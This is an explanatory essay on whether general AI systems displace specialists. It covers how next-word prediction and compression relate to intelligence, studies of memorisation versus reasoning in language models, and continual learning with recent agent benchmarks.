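On this view, an AI that needs to fold a protein and doesn't know how would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read the textbooks and try to invent it. Richards wondered whether a system that relies on many specialists should be called an AGI. Byrnes answered that the term should mean a system that can find, use and build the tools it needs.

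Byrnes and Drexler both expect specialised tools, and their accounts both require something that can produce new ones. They disagree about whether that something will be a single agent that plans and acts for itself. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest composing specialists into systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". That works if engineers know which combinations they will need, and having to know what will be needed was also the difficulty with the bundle.

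### When general systems displace specialists

Cost is another reason to expect general systems to spread. If a specialist model costs £200,000 to build and saves 10p per use compared with a general model, it pays for itself after two million uses. A hospital network that reads millions of scans should probably buy it. A small charity that needs to answer one letter shouldn't, and much office work consists of one-off tasks like this. The fixed budget in the argument for specialists is also unrealistic, because a developer whose model serves thousands of purposes can afford to spend far more on it than the developer of a single-purpose model.

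General methods have displaced specialised ones. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers once used separate hand-designed techniques for images and text, then different neural networks for each, and now use the same design, the transformer, for nearly everything. This is good evidence that methods have become more general, but weaker evidence that finished systems have, because a general method can still produce narrow systems, as it did with AlphaGo's successors.

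The case for a single broad system is stronger if learning one task helps with others. Hassabis told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that when large models get better at coding, their general reasoning can improve too, though he wanted "a lot more evidence" of such transfer. Supporters of specialists would expect adding unrelated tasks to soon reduce performance. The cleanest test would be to train a specialist and a generalist with equal computing and compare them on the specialist's task. A user might care more about a cruder test, whether the best available system for a job was built for that job.

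The clearest shift from specialised to general systems came in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. The systems' combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. In 2025 a version of Gemini, the company's general language model, worked from the problems' ordinary wording and reached the gold-medal standard within the students' time limit. An experimental general reasoning model from OpenAI did the same.

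This is a real win for general systems, but the comparison is imperfect. A year had passed, and the companies didn't publish how much computing the systems used. DeepMind had also partly specialised its general model, Gemini, by giving it extra training on mathematics and some advice about olympiad problems.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a group of academics who argue, partly on the evidence of gold medals at olympiads, that AI has already reached general intelligence. They say it doesn't require universal mastery, because no person can do every cognitive task. Their argument is a fair reply to LeCun's use of chess, but it doesn't show how well the same models learn something new, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares, Chollet, and Goldfeder and colleagues all want to know.

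Specialized systems still have an advantage in some areas. Goldfeder and colleagues still used AlphaFold as their example of a successful system in February 2026, and the uneven skills that Epoch AI found in Claude models suggest that there are limits to how far skill at one task transfers to others. But a general agent doesn't have to predict protein structures better than AlphaFold to be useful to a biologist. It can run AlphaFold, read the result and decide which experiment to suggest next, so the two kinds of system no longer compete for jobs like that.

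## How next-word prediction came to cover many tasks

The general language models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad began as next-word predictors. Next-word prediction was once a standard example of a narrow application. Phone keyboards used it to suggest the next word of a message, and speech recognisers used it to choose between phrases that sound alike. Prediction became the main route to broad systems because people write about nearly everything they do, and a program can't predict their writing very well without picking up some of what they know.

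### Scoring a prediction

Next-word prediction means training a model to give high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next in a text. The objective is the average negative log probability of the words that actually came next:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *N* is the number of words, and *p* is the probability the model gave each word after seeing the words before it. Training lowers the loss. The loss is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Developers usually use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

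Suppose the text is "the kettle is boiling" and a model gives the words these probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/8 | 3 |
| kettle | 1/64 | 6 |
| is | 1/2 | 1 |
| boiling | 1/4 | 2 |

The total is 12 bits, so the average is 3 bits per word. If more training raises the probability of "boiling" to 1/2, the total falls to 11 and the average to 2.75. A word the model rated at one in a million adds about 20 bits, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

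Some words are much harder to predict than "boiling":

- "Maya bought three notebooks at £4 each and paid with a £20 note, so her change was £..."
- "The capital of Australia is..."
- "Tom hid the letter in the clock. While he was out, Ana moved it to the piano stool. Tom came home and went straight to the..."

Predicting the next word can take different skills, depending on the text. If a word problem asks for Maya's change, getting the answer of £8 takes a multiplication and a subtraction. If a sentence asks for the capital of Australia, a model that knew only which cities people mention alongside Australia would probably favour Sydney over Canberra. If a story has Tom go to the clock for a letter because he doesn't know that Ana moved it, a good prediction depends on keeping track of what he believes.

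A model that can't do Maya's sum might spread its probability evenly over 16 plausible amounts, for a loss of 4 bits. A model that can do it might give the right amount a probability of 0.93, for a loss of about 0.1 bits. But if only one word in 100,000 depends on a sum like this, learning to do sums lowers the average loss by just 0.00004 bits per word. A small network can lower its loss far more by using its weights for grammar and common phrases. This is probably a large part of why rarer skills appeared only when developers trained much bigger networks on much more text.

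The objective doesn't specify how a model should make good predictions. A model could learn to add, or it could memorise many sums.

### Compression as a test of intelligence

The idea that predicting text takes knowledge of the world is older than the large models. In 1999, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that researchers could measure AI by how far a program can compress a standard body of text. Mahoney (2009) explains in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* why better prediction makes a smaller file. If a model gives a text the probability *p*, a computer can store that text in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. With the model above, "the kettle is boiling" would take about 12 bits, compared with 168 in ordinary storage. To recover the text, the computer runs the same model to get the same probabilities.

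Mahoney called predicting text "AI-hard", meaning that solving it would amount to solving every other problem about text. In speech recognition, for example, "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost the same, so a recogniser has to estimate which one people are more likely to say. Another of his examples is the Turing test. The probability of an answer, given a question, is the probability of the question and answer together divided by the probability of the question. A program that could calculate these probabilities exactly could reply just as people do, and a judge could not tell the difference. It would also copy people's mistakes, since the most likely reply isn't always true.

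Mahoney also asked whether anyone could learn enough from text alone. He thought that any knowledge a tester can check in words can also be learned from words. A blind person can say what colour the sky is because other people have told them. Swimming can't be learned this way, but a written test can't check whether someone can swim. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, describes a 2023 experiment that supports him. Researchers asked language models to rate how similar pairs of colours, tastes, sounds and other sensations were, based on written descriptions. The models' ratings generally agreed well with people's, and larger models agreed better. This is some evidence against Hawkins's view that a model of the world has to come from sensing and moving, at least for the parts of the world that people describe often.

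In 2006 Marcus Hutter funded a contest based on the same idea. Entrants compress an extract from Wikipedia, originally 100 megabytes and now one gigabyte. The size of the decompression program counts too, since otherwise someone could hide the whole extract inside it. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page, the September 2024 record is 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per character.

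Legg and Hutter had put the best compressors of 2007 at about 1.5 bits per character of English and people at about 1. They nonetheless doubted that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general AI. They also pointed out that a young child knows a great deal about getting by in the world, and that little of it would help to compress an encyclopedia. The contest bears out the first doubt. The winning program is below their figure for people, and all it does is compress. (The comparison is loose, because the Wikipedia file contains formatting codes that are easy to predict, and nobody has measured how well people would do on it.)

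The contest's rules also kept out large models, the approach that worked. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger than its rival that saves 0.01 bits per byte makes up for its size only after about 800 terabytes of text, 800,000 times the size of the contest file. Mahoney chose one gigabyte because it is roughly what a person reads and hears in a lifetime, and because he feared that with much more text a program could judge sentences by counting them instead of learning any rules. Developers instead trained on far more text. By 2023, Mahoney was reporting that the top programs on his benchmark used neural networks like those in large language models.

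### From text predictor to agent

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and was trained on the same objective of predicting the next word. Its greater size let it sensibly continue a wider range of text. Fluency alone needs far fewer weights. Antikythera's chapter describes models with only ten million weights that were trained on stories a three- or four-year-old could follow, and that could reliably understand similar stories. So most of a large model's size seems to be used to cover more subjects and rarer skills.

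GPT-3 also made in-context learning widely known, in which a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its input, with its weights unchanged. If the input lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with an English word, the likeliest continuation is its translation. The user could now choose the task, whereas in a narrow system the developers choose it beforehand. GPT-3 did many tasks unreliably, though. In OpenAI's tests it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers about 80% of the time and five-digit numbers less than 10% of the time. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 wasn't simply looking up the sums. But it hadn't learned the method taught in schools either, which works for any number of digits.

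A plain predictor continues a text and doesn't necessarily do what the text asks. Given "Write to my landlord about the damp", it might add "and send a copy to the council". Developers therefore train models further on instructions paired with good responses. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did this with a model that had read only text from before 1931. They couldn't use modern examples without teaching it modern habits, so they made instructions and responses out of etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then trained the model on new requests, using a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its replies. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Some modern habits got in anyway, and an earlier version came out of this stage writing in the style of internet list articles.

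Training on instructions mostly makes the skills a model learned from text easier to use. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can add skill. The model writes many attempts at a problem in mathematics or programming, a program checks each answer or runs the code, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Because the model is rewarded for being right rather than for matching what somebody wrote, it can in principle become better than the writers it learned from. It also learns to write out long chains of reasoning, try an approach, notice when it fails and go back. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answer, a limit that Smith built into his definition of intelligence in 2006.

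Tools then let the model act. Software around it runs the commands it writes and adds the results to the text it continues from. A model that adds long numbers badly can run a calculator. With enough turns of this loop, it can look for a fault in a program, change the code, test it and try again. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the length of tasks that models complete half the time grew from about 30 seconds of skilled human work in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

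### Speech recognition as one ability among many

Speech recognisers once contained a language model as a component. In many current systems, speech recognition is an ability of the language model.

Whisper was a step toward a general model that can listen, because its decoder predicts the next word using both the preceding text and the sound. To build such a model, developers can start with a language model and add an encoder that turns sound into the same kind of internal numbers that the model uses for pieces of text. After training on recordings paired with text, the model still predicts the next piece of text, with the sound as part of its input. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Google's Gemini models accept speech directly.

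A user of a general model can ask for a transcript, a summary in Dutch, or a list of the caller's promises, which Whisper had no marker for. If the user also pastes in the day's delivery list, the model can work out that the parcel is for Mrs Hall and not Mrs Hull. Nobody had to build a separate system for each of these requests. However, a model that has learned what people usually say may write the usual phrase when the caller said something odd, and a small dedicated recogniser will often be cheaper to run.

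### Stored routines or general methods?

Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives a sceptical explanation of this breadth. A language model stores millions of small text-processing programs as it learns to predict text, and a prompt works like an address that retrieves one. The model can blend neighbouring programs, so it can explain how to sort a list in the voice of a pirate. But it can't assemble programs into a new one by itself, so it is "helpless" when a problem has no close equivalent in its training data.

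Chollet gives the example of the trick question about whether a kilo of steel is heavier than a kilo of feathers. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that the two weigh the same even when asked about ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers. Companies later fixed this error, but Chollet thinks they fix such failures one at a time, and he says more than 25,000 people work full time supplying better answers. He also reports that models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while their scores on the first version of ARC, his puzzle test, rose only from 0% to about 10%.

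Chollet believes that everything people meet is made up of a fairly small number of ideas, endlessly recombined, so an intelligent person handles a new situation by combining old ideas in a new way. He therefore doesn't object to stored routines as such, and the disagreement is about whether language models can combine them in new ways.

Chollet accepts one exception. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% on ARC at about $200 a puzzle, and 88% at over $20,000 a puzzle. He calls this the first sign of real fluid intelligence in an AI model, but credits it to searching for a solution during the test, not to a bigger store of patterns. He also thought much of o3's performance was brute force, and his harder second set of puzzles was meant to show this. Models have since largely solved that set too.

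Roitblat argues that people do the difficult part by turning each problem into one of predicting language patterns. In his example, the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. A computer could try every arrangement. A person may notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Roitblat says that a language model can repeat this insight because people have published it, but could not find an insight that nobody has written down.

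The opposite view is that reasoning is just more prediction. Antikythera's chapter points out that the same model, with the same training objective, can fall for common traps when it answers quickly and avoid them when it writes out intermediate steps. Each step becomes input for the next. If this view is right, developers don't have to add a separate reasoning faculty. But this doesn't show how far the steps can go beyond familiar material.

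### Experiments with unfamiliar problems

Exam scores for these models can't settle this, because the exams may have been in their training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers remove part of a benchmark question and ask a model to restore it. Leading commercial models could restore missing answer options from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, far more often than chance.

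In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested language models on three sets of 500 chess positions that differed in familiarity. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the unusual positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position that was in the database. For the scattered positions, it put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which gives legal positions that would almost never come up in a game. The team described each position in a standard text notation and asked for the best move, and a strong chess program scored the answers.

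With reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, the models broke the rules of chess far more often in unfamiliar positions:

| Model | Illegal moves, familiar | Illegal moves, unusual | Illegal moves, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in every position, so a model that had fully learned how a bishop moves should still move it correctly when the board looks strange. The results are good evidence that these models rely heavily on familiar patterns when they answer quickly. The figures for Claude overstate the problem, because nearly half of the answers counted as illegal were moves in faulty notation. The overall pattern still held when the team scored the moves in a second notation.

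GPT-5 played much better with more reasoning. The team measured each move by how much worse it was than the best one, in hundredths of a pawn. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell by 65% to 299 on scattered positions, about the value of a knight, and by 77% to 12 on familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. That seems too strong to me, because memory can't help much with positions that don't arise in real games, and GPT-5 still cut its losses there by almost two thirds. The scattered positions may also be harder, which could explain some of the remaining gap between them and the familiar ones. Leela Chess Zero, a dedicated chess program that never made an illegal move, had average losses between 4 and 54 depending on the type of position. The team had no human players for comparison.

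Levine and colleagues also tested their pre-1931 model, which has 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion pieces of text, on a different kind of unfamiliar task. They gave it some short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. It did far worse than a matching model trained on the modern web, and every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

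Choosing the right character to change suggests that the model had some grasp of what it means to undo an operation. Chollet could call the change a small edit to a retrieved pattern, but there was no Python function to retrieve. The text was imperfectly filtered, and the model knew a little about the Second World War, but a few stray facts about the 1940s would not have taught it Python. Performance improved slowly as the model got larger. The experiment supports the existence of a general but weak method, and it would be much more convincing if a larger model could write a 20-line program.

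Models in 2026 have had much less success at inventing methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. When Prime Intellect had agents improve a training method without internet access, the components that worked all resembled published ones.

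AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which AI agents had six days to work on the main question of each of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day and kept working on unpromising ones. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the versions they reviewed, and two papers is a very small sample.

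Discoveries in mathematics count strongly against Roitblat's claim that language models can't solve problems without a published answer. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) discusses discoveries that seem to have come from models given generic prompts. One is Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis. In Anthropic's account, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. METR cautions that a generic prompt can hide human expertise in the choice of problem, in the training and in the checking of the answer. That expertise affects who deserves credit, but nobody could have supplied a new result in advance.

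The difference may be largely due to how easy the work is to check. Suppose a solution takes 100 bits to write down, far too many for Smith's kind of blind search. If a language model gives the solution a probability of one in a million, it should come up after about a million attempts, and a checker can pick it out. Training on text supplies the prior that the universal learner lacked, and search can then reach combinations that nobody has written down. When there is no checker, as in judging whether a research idea deserves another week, the result depends more on what training made likely. This explanation fits both the mathematics and the rejected papers, but the models also differed, and no experiment has yet varied only the checking.

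### Does one objective mean one task?

A speech recogniser, a chess program and GPT-3 were each trained on essentially one objective, but only GPT-3 became broad. A single objective therefore doesn't make a system narrow. Breadth depends more on how many different skills improve the score. A recogniser's error rate falls only with skills that help with transcription, while knowledge of almost anything people write about can slightly lower a next-word predictor's loss. The older argument wrongly assumed that an objective simple enough to write on one line must describe a simple task.

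A weaker version of the claim is still right. Models are most reliable on problems close to their training, and their quick answers get much worse as problems become less familiar. Reasoning and search help with unfamiliar problems, especially when the results can be checked. Next-word prediction alone did not produce the agents of 2026. Developers also added ratings, instructions, checkable problems and tools, each of which involved more human choices. Roitblat is right that these choices are easy to overlook. He cites a 2024 study that compared doctors with a "standalone" language model, although the researchers had spent much time refining its prompt. What a model learns from examples in its input doesn't change its weights, so it starts the next conversation without that knowledge unless someone has saved it or trained the model again.

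## Learning new tasks after training has ended

Nobody can list in advance everything a general system will meet, so it has to keep learning after its developers release it. Hawkins makes this one of his four requirements, and Smith's universal learner never stops searching for better programs. Researchers call it continual learning when a system gains new skills while keeping its old ones, as a bank clerk who moves to the mortgage desk still knows how to open an account.

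*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work for AI agents, puts the idea in one formula:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *s* is whatever the system stores outside the weights, such as notes, and *e* is its latest experience. *U* is the procedure that turns experience into changes. Most deployed language models have fixed weights, so only *s* can change.

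### Why developers freeze the weights

If every conversation changed a model's weights, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones would probably wear away its earlier training, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Developers also test a model before they release it, and the results apply only to the weights they tested. Many customers share one copy of the weights, so a fact the model learned from one company might turn up in an answer to a competitor.

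Changing weights usefully also takes a lot of examples. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes one model that does learn while in use. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. It has over 400 million requests a day to learn from, all with the same objective, which is far more than a single office produces.

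### What context, notes and retraining can carry

Suppose an AI agent orders stock for a garden centre. On Monday the manager tells it that one nursery quotes its prices per tray of 12 plants.

For the rest of that session, the correction is part of the agent's input, so the agent can divide by 12. With in-context learning, the agent needs only one mention of a fact, and it can also pick up things nobody stated, such as how formal the manager likes emails to be. But the agent loses all of it when the session ends, and a session can hold only a limited amount of information.

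In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel considers whether one session with a model could hold the six months of experience that a new employee often needs to become useful. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 2 million words over about 1,000 working hours. That is roughly 2.7 million tokens, the units that models process. Several models accept one to two million tokens, so the words nearly fit, but what the employee sees does not, because an hour of video takes about a million tokens. Storage is also a problem. Meta's Llama 3 70B builds up 320 kilobytes of working data per token, so 2.7 million tokens would take about 860 gigabytes, six times as much as its weights.

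Instead, the agent could write "price is per tray of 12" in a file, and the software around it could add the file to later sessions. Notes last, they can be specific to one customer, and the manager can read and correct them. However, they can record only what somebody can put into words, and they help only if the software finds the right one at the right moment. Patel compares this to a student who tries a saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another beginner, who may find them helpful but still can't play.

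Developers also retrain their models from time to time on newer text and more practice problems. Retraining changes the weights, so it can teach skills that are hard to write down, and every user benefits. But it is slow and expensive, and it is unlikely to teach the model about one nursery's trays, which may never appear in the training data.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Retraining can also overwrite what a neural network has already learned. Researchers described this problem in 1989 after training a network on one task and then another. They called it catastrophic interference, and it is now better known as catastrophic forgetting. Whisper, for example, got worse at English after it was trained on Irish.

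A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose task A has the loss (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)² and task B has the loss (*w*₁ − 3)². Training starts with both weights at 0 and uses gradient descent to reduce the loss.

| Stage | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| After training on A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| After training on B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
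| Weights that solve both | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Task A depends only on the sum of the weights, so its loss has the same slope with respect to each weight, and training on A raises both to 1. Task B depends only on *w*₁, so training on B raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ at 1. The sum is now 4 instead of 2, and the loss on A returns to 4, its value before training.

The system had the capacity for both skills, since the weights (3, −1) solve both tasks. But training on B alone doesn't move *w*₂ towards −1. A large network has far more capacity, but many of its skills rely on the same weights, so new training can still damage old skills.

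### Four kinds of remedy

Replay means mixing old examples into the new training. In the two-weight case, the system would start from (1, 1) and train on both losses together. Task B raises *w*₁, which brings the sum above 2, so task A lowers both weights, and training settles only at (3, −1). AI companies use replay, but they need to have kept suitable old examples. A broad model's old skills cover almost everything people write about, so a small sample of old examples may miss some of those skills.

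Developers can also protect the weights that matter most to old skills by adding a penalty for changing them. Task A depends equally on both weights, so the simplest penalty is (*w*₁ − 1)² + (*w*₂ − 1)². Training on B with this penalty ends at (2, 1), with a loss of 1 on each task, although other weights would solve both tasks perfectly. The penalty fails to find them because it treats each weight separately, while A depends only on their sum. A more exact penalty would have to track pairs of weights, and a billion weights form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

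A third method freezes the old weights and adds new ones. If task B gets its own extra weight *a*, its loss becomes (*w*₁ + *a* − 3)², and training sets *a* to 2. Task A keeps its perfect score as long as the system can identify which task it is doing and use *a* only for task B. The popular version for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it can add as few as 65,536 trainable weights, 0.4% of the block's size. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn it into a book on an unrelated subject.

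Finally, some models update part of themselves while they run. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen main model, and the module's weights change when the input is surprising. *Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, goes further by having different parts of a model learn at different speeds, so that fast parts can take in new information while slow ones preserve the old. Its experiments include answering questions about long documents, but these tasks are much shorter than months of work.

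Patel is hopeful about a technique called on-policy self-distillation. At the garden centre, it would work like this:

1. The agent works through a long session, with the manager's corrections in its input.
2. Developers take a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the session, and give it a similar order to place.
3. They adjust the fresh copy's weights until its predictions match those of the experienced one.

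The fresh copy should then divide by 12 without anybody telling it to. The method doesn't need a program to check the answers, and it doesn't teach the model to recite the whole transcript. But it can only pass on what the model learned during the session.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks learned the early tasks well but gradually became worse at learning new ones, until they did little better than a simple model with no hidden layers.

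One reason networks lose the ability to learn is that some of their units stop responding. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If training makes the total negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect its output, so the training algorithm has no basis for adjusting them. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks learning by continually resetting a small share of the least useful units. Their networks were tiny compared with today's language models, so it is unclear how serious the problem would be for a large model that kept learning for years.

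### Measuring what experience adds

A high score after a long series of tasks doesn't show that a system learned anything along the way, since it may have been good at the tasks from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once with its past experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. They measured:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

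If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, using as few queries as possible. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so part of what the agent learned becomes wrong. In another, the agent scans radio signals and has to remember transmitters that have gone quiet.

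The largest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input. Agents clearly learned from experience in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all in poker, a programming task and studies of disease. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats systems built to manage memory, but this holds for only some of the systems they tested. The most expensive system, which maintains a written playbook, gained only 8.6%. But with GPT-5.4, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for plain history. They did not test any method that changes the model's weights.

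Other evidence on notes is mixed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which a language model kept rewriting its stored notes. The notes helped at first, but with continued rewriting the agent did worse than it would have with no memory. On the other hand, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of connected tasks spread over several sessions, replacing an active memory system with a long input cut task completion from over 80% to about 45%. Plain history may work best when everything relevant fits comfortably in the input, as it often could in the series of tens of problems that Asawa and colleagues used.

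Good feedback also matters. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), agents wrote reusable instructions for themselves and revised them. Revising helped mainly when the feedback came from outside the agent, and the agents' instructions still worked much worse than those written by people.

Experience can help within a single long task too. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks for 12 hours each, either in one continuous run or in six fresh two-hour attempts with only the best result kept. The continuous runs did better on average. Some of that advantage may come from keeping half-finished work rather than from learning how to do the task.

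### Agents, students and new jobs

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with college students on 20 text games invented for the study. The rules were hidden and often strange. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players got five attempts at each game, or ten at the hardest ones, and 21 to 30 students played each game. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so the agents could improve only by using records of earlier attempts.

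The table gives scores on a common scale, averaged over the games. Improvement is the difference between a player's early and late attempts.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
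| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

The strongest agents beat the typical student at these games, since the typical student can't have done better than the top five, whose best attempts averaged 75.1. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top students had higher peak scores than any agent, but this compares the best of more than 20 people, chosen separately for each game, with an average over an agent's runs.

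The improvement came from the records of earlier attempts. One model, Kimi K3, improved by 16.9 points with its full history and by only 0.3 when it started each attempt with none. Agents were more likely than the leading students to repeat a strategy that had only partly worked. After a worse attempt, those students set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. In a game about making gems, one agent tried a combination that failed, then wrote a rule against trying many others, including one that would have worked.

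Some agents also learned the answer without learning why it worked. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt when everything stayed the same, but by only 2.23 when the characters or layout changed between attempts and the rules did not. Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.10 to 3.51.

These games take far less time than learning a job. *Continual Learning Exam* gets closer, with 120 sets of five linked assignments that professionals wrote from their own work. In one set, an engineer's assistant decides which fixes an old chip design needs, diagnoses a fault, applies the fixes, gets them through a security review and then writes warnings for customers. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of assignments when it could submit only once. When it got feedback after a failure and could try again, it passed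 47.7% and finished only 28 of the 120 sets.

Those results are weaker evidence about learning than they seem. A submission has to meet every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. An agent that met each one 98% of the time, independently, would pass only 58% of assignments. An agent that fails one assignment also loses all the later ones in the set. The benchmark has no human scores, and nobody ran the agents again with their memories wiped between sets, so the results don't separate learning from existing ability.

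*The Agent's First Day* (2026) simulates new employees who must handle several tasks at once and find things out as they go. The best of the 2025 models it tested succeeded 35% of the time. Together these tests show that agents with fixed weights learn from experience over hours or a few dozen problems, though unreliably. They don't show how such an agent would compare with a person after six months in the same job.

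### How much does continual learning matter?

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called the lack of continual learning "a huge bottleneck". Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for producing the Dwarkesh Podcast, and found it hard to get humanlike work out of the models. In a later essay on the podcast's site, Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Sutskever also considers continual learning a major gap.

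Others think developers can work around the gap or close it soon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued more modestly that models could transform the world even if they never gained the ability. That may be right, but a very useful system can still be unable to learn a job.

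The argument for working around the gap is that a model is trained once and then used in billions of sessions, so inefficient training is acceptable. On this view, the model's ability to learn within a session is what matters, and that has been improving. With enough practice on varied tasks that a program can check, models might learn almost anything from a long enough input.

Patel replies in the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay that many valuable skills don't allow this kind of practice. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming problem, but they can't all run the same election campaign to compare the results. For such skills, a system has to learn from a small amount of real experience. Patel also argues that people learn by compressing their experience into intuitions, not by keeping a full record of every day, and that this helps them apply it to new situations.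 Models, meanwhile, are exposed to how millions of organisations work, but almost none of that information goes back into their weights.

This argument is strong for jobs where experience is scarce and hard to describe. It is weaker where a page of notes would be enough, as it would for much office knowledge, like the tray prices. Nobody knows how far practice on checkable tasks improves learning on tasks that can't be checked, and the two sides disagree mostly about that. Douglas's deadline has nearly passed, and the agents in the October 2026 benchmarks still ran with fixed weights.

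Patel's forecasts have since changed a great deal. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected it by 2030, because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics and its growing contribution to AI research.

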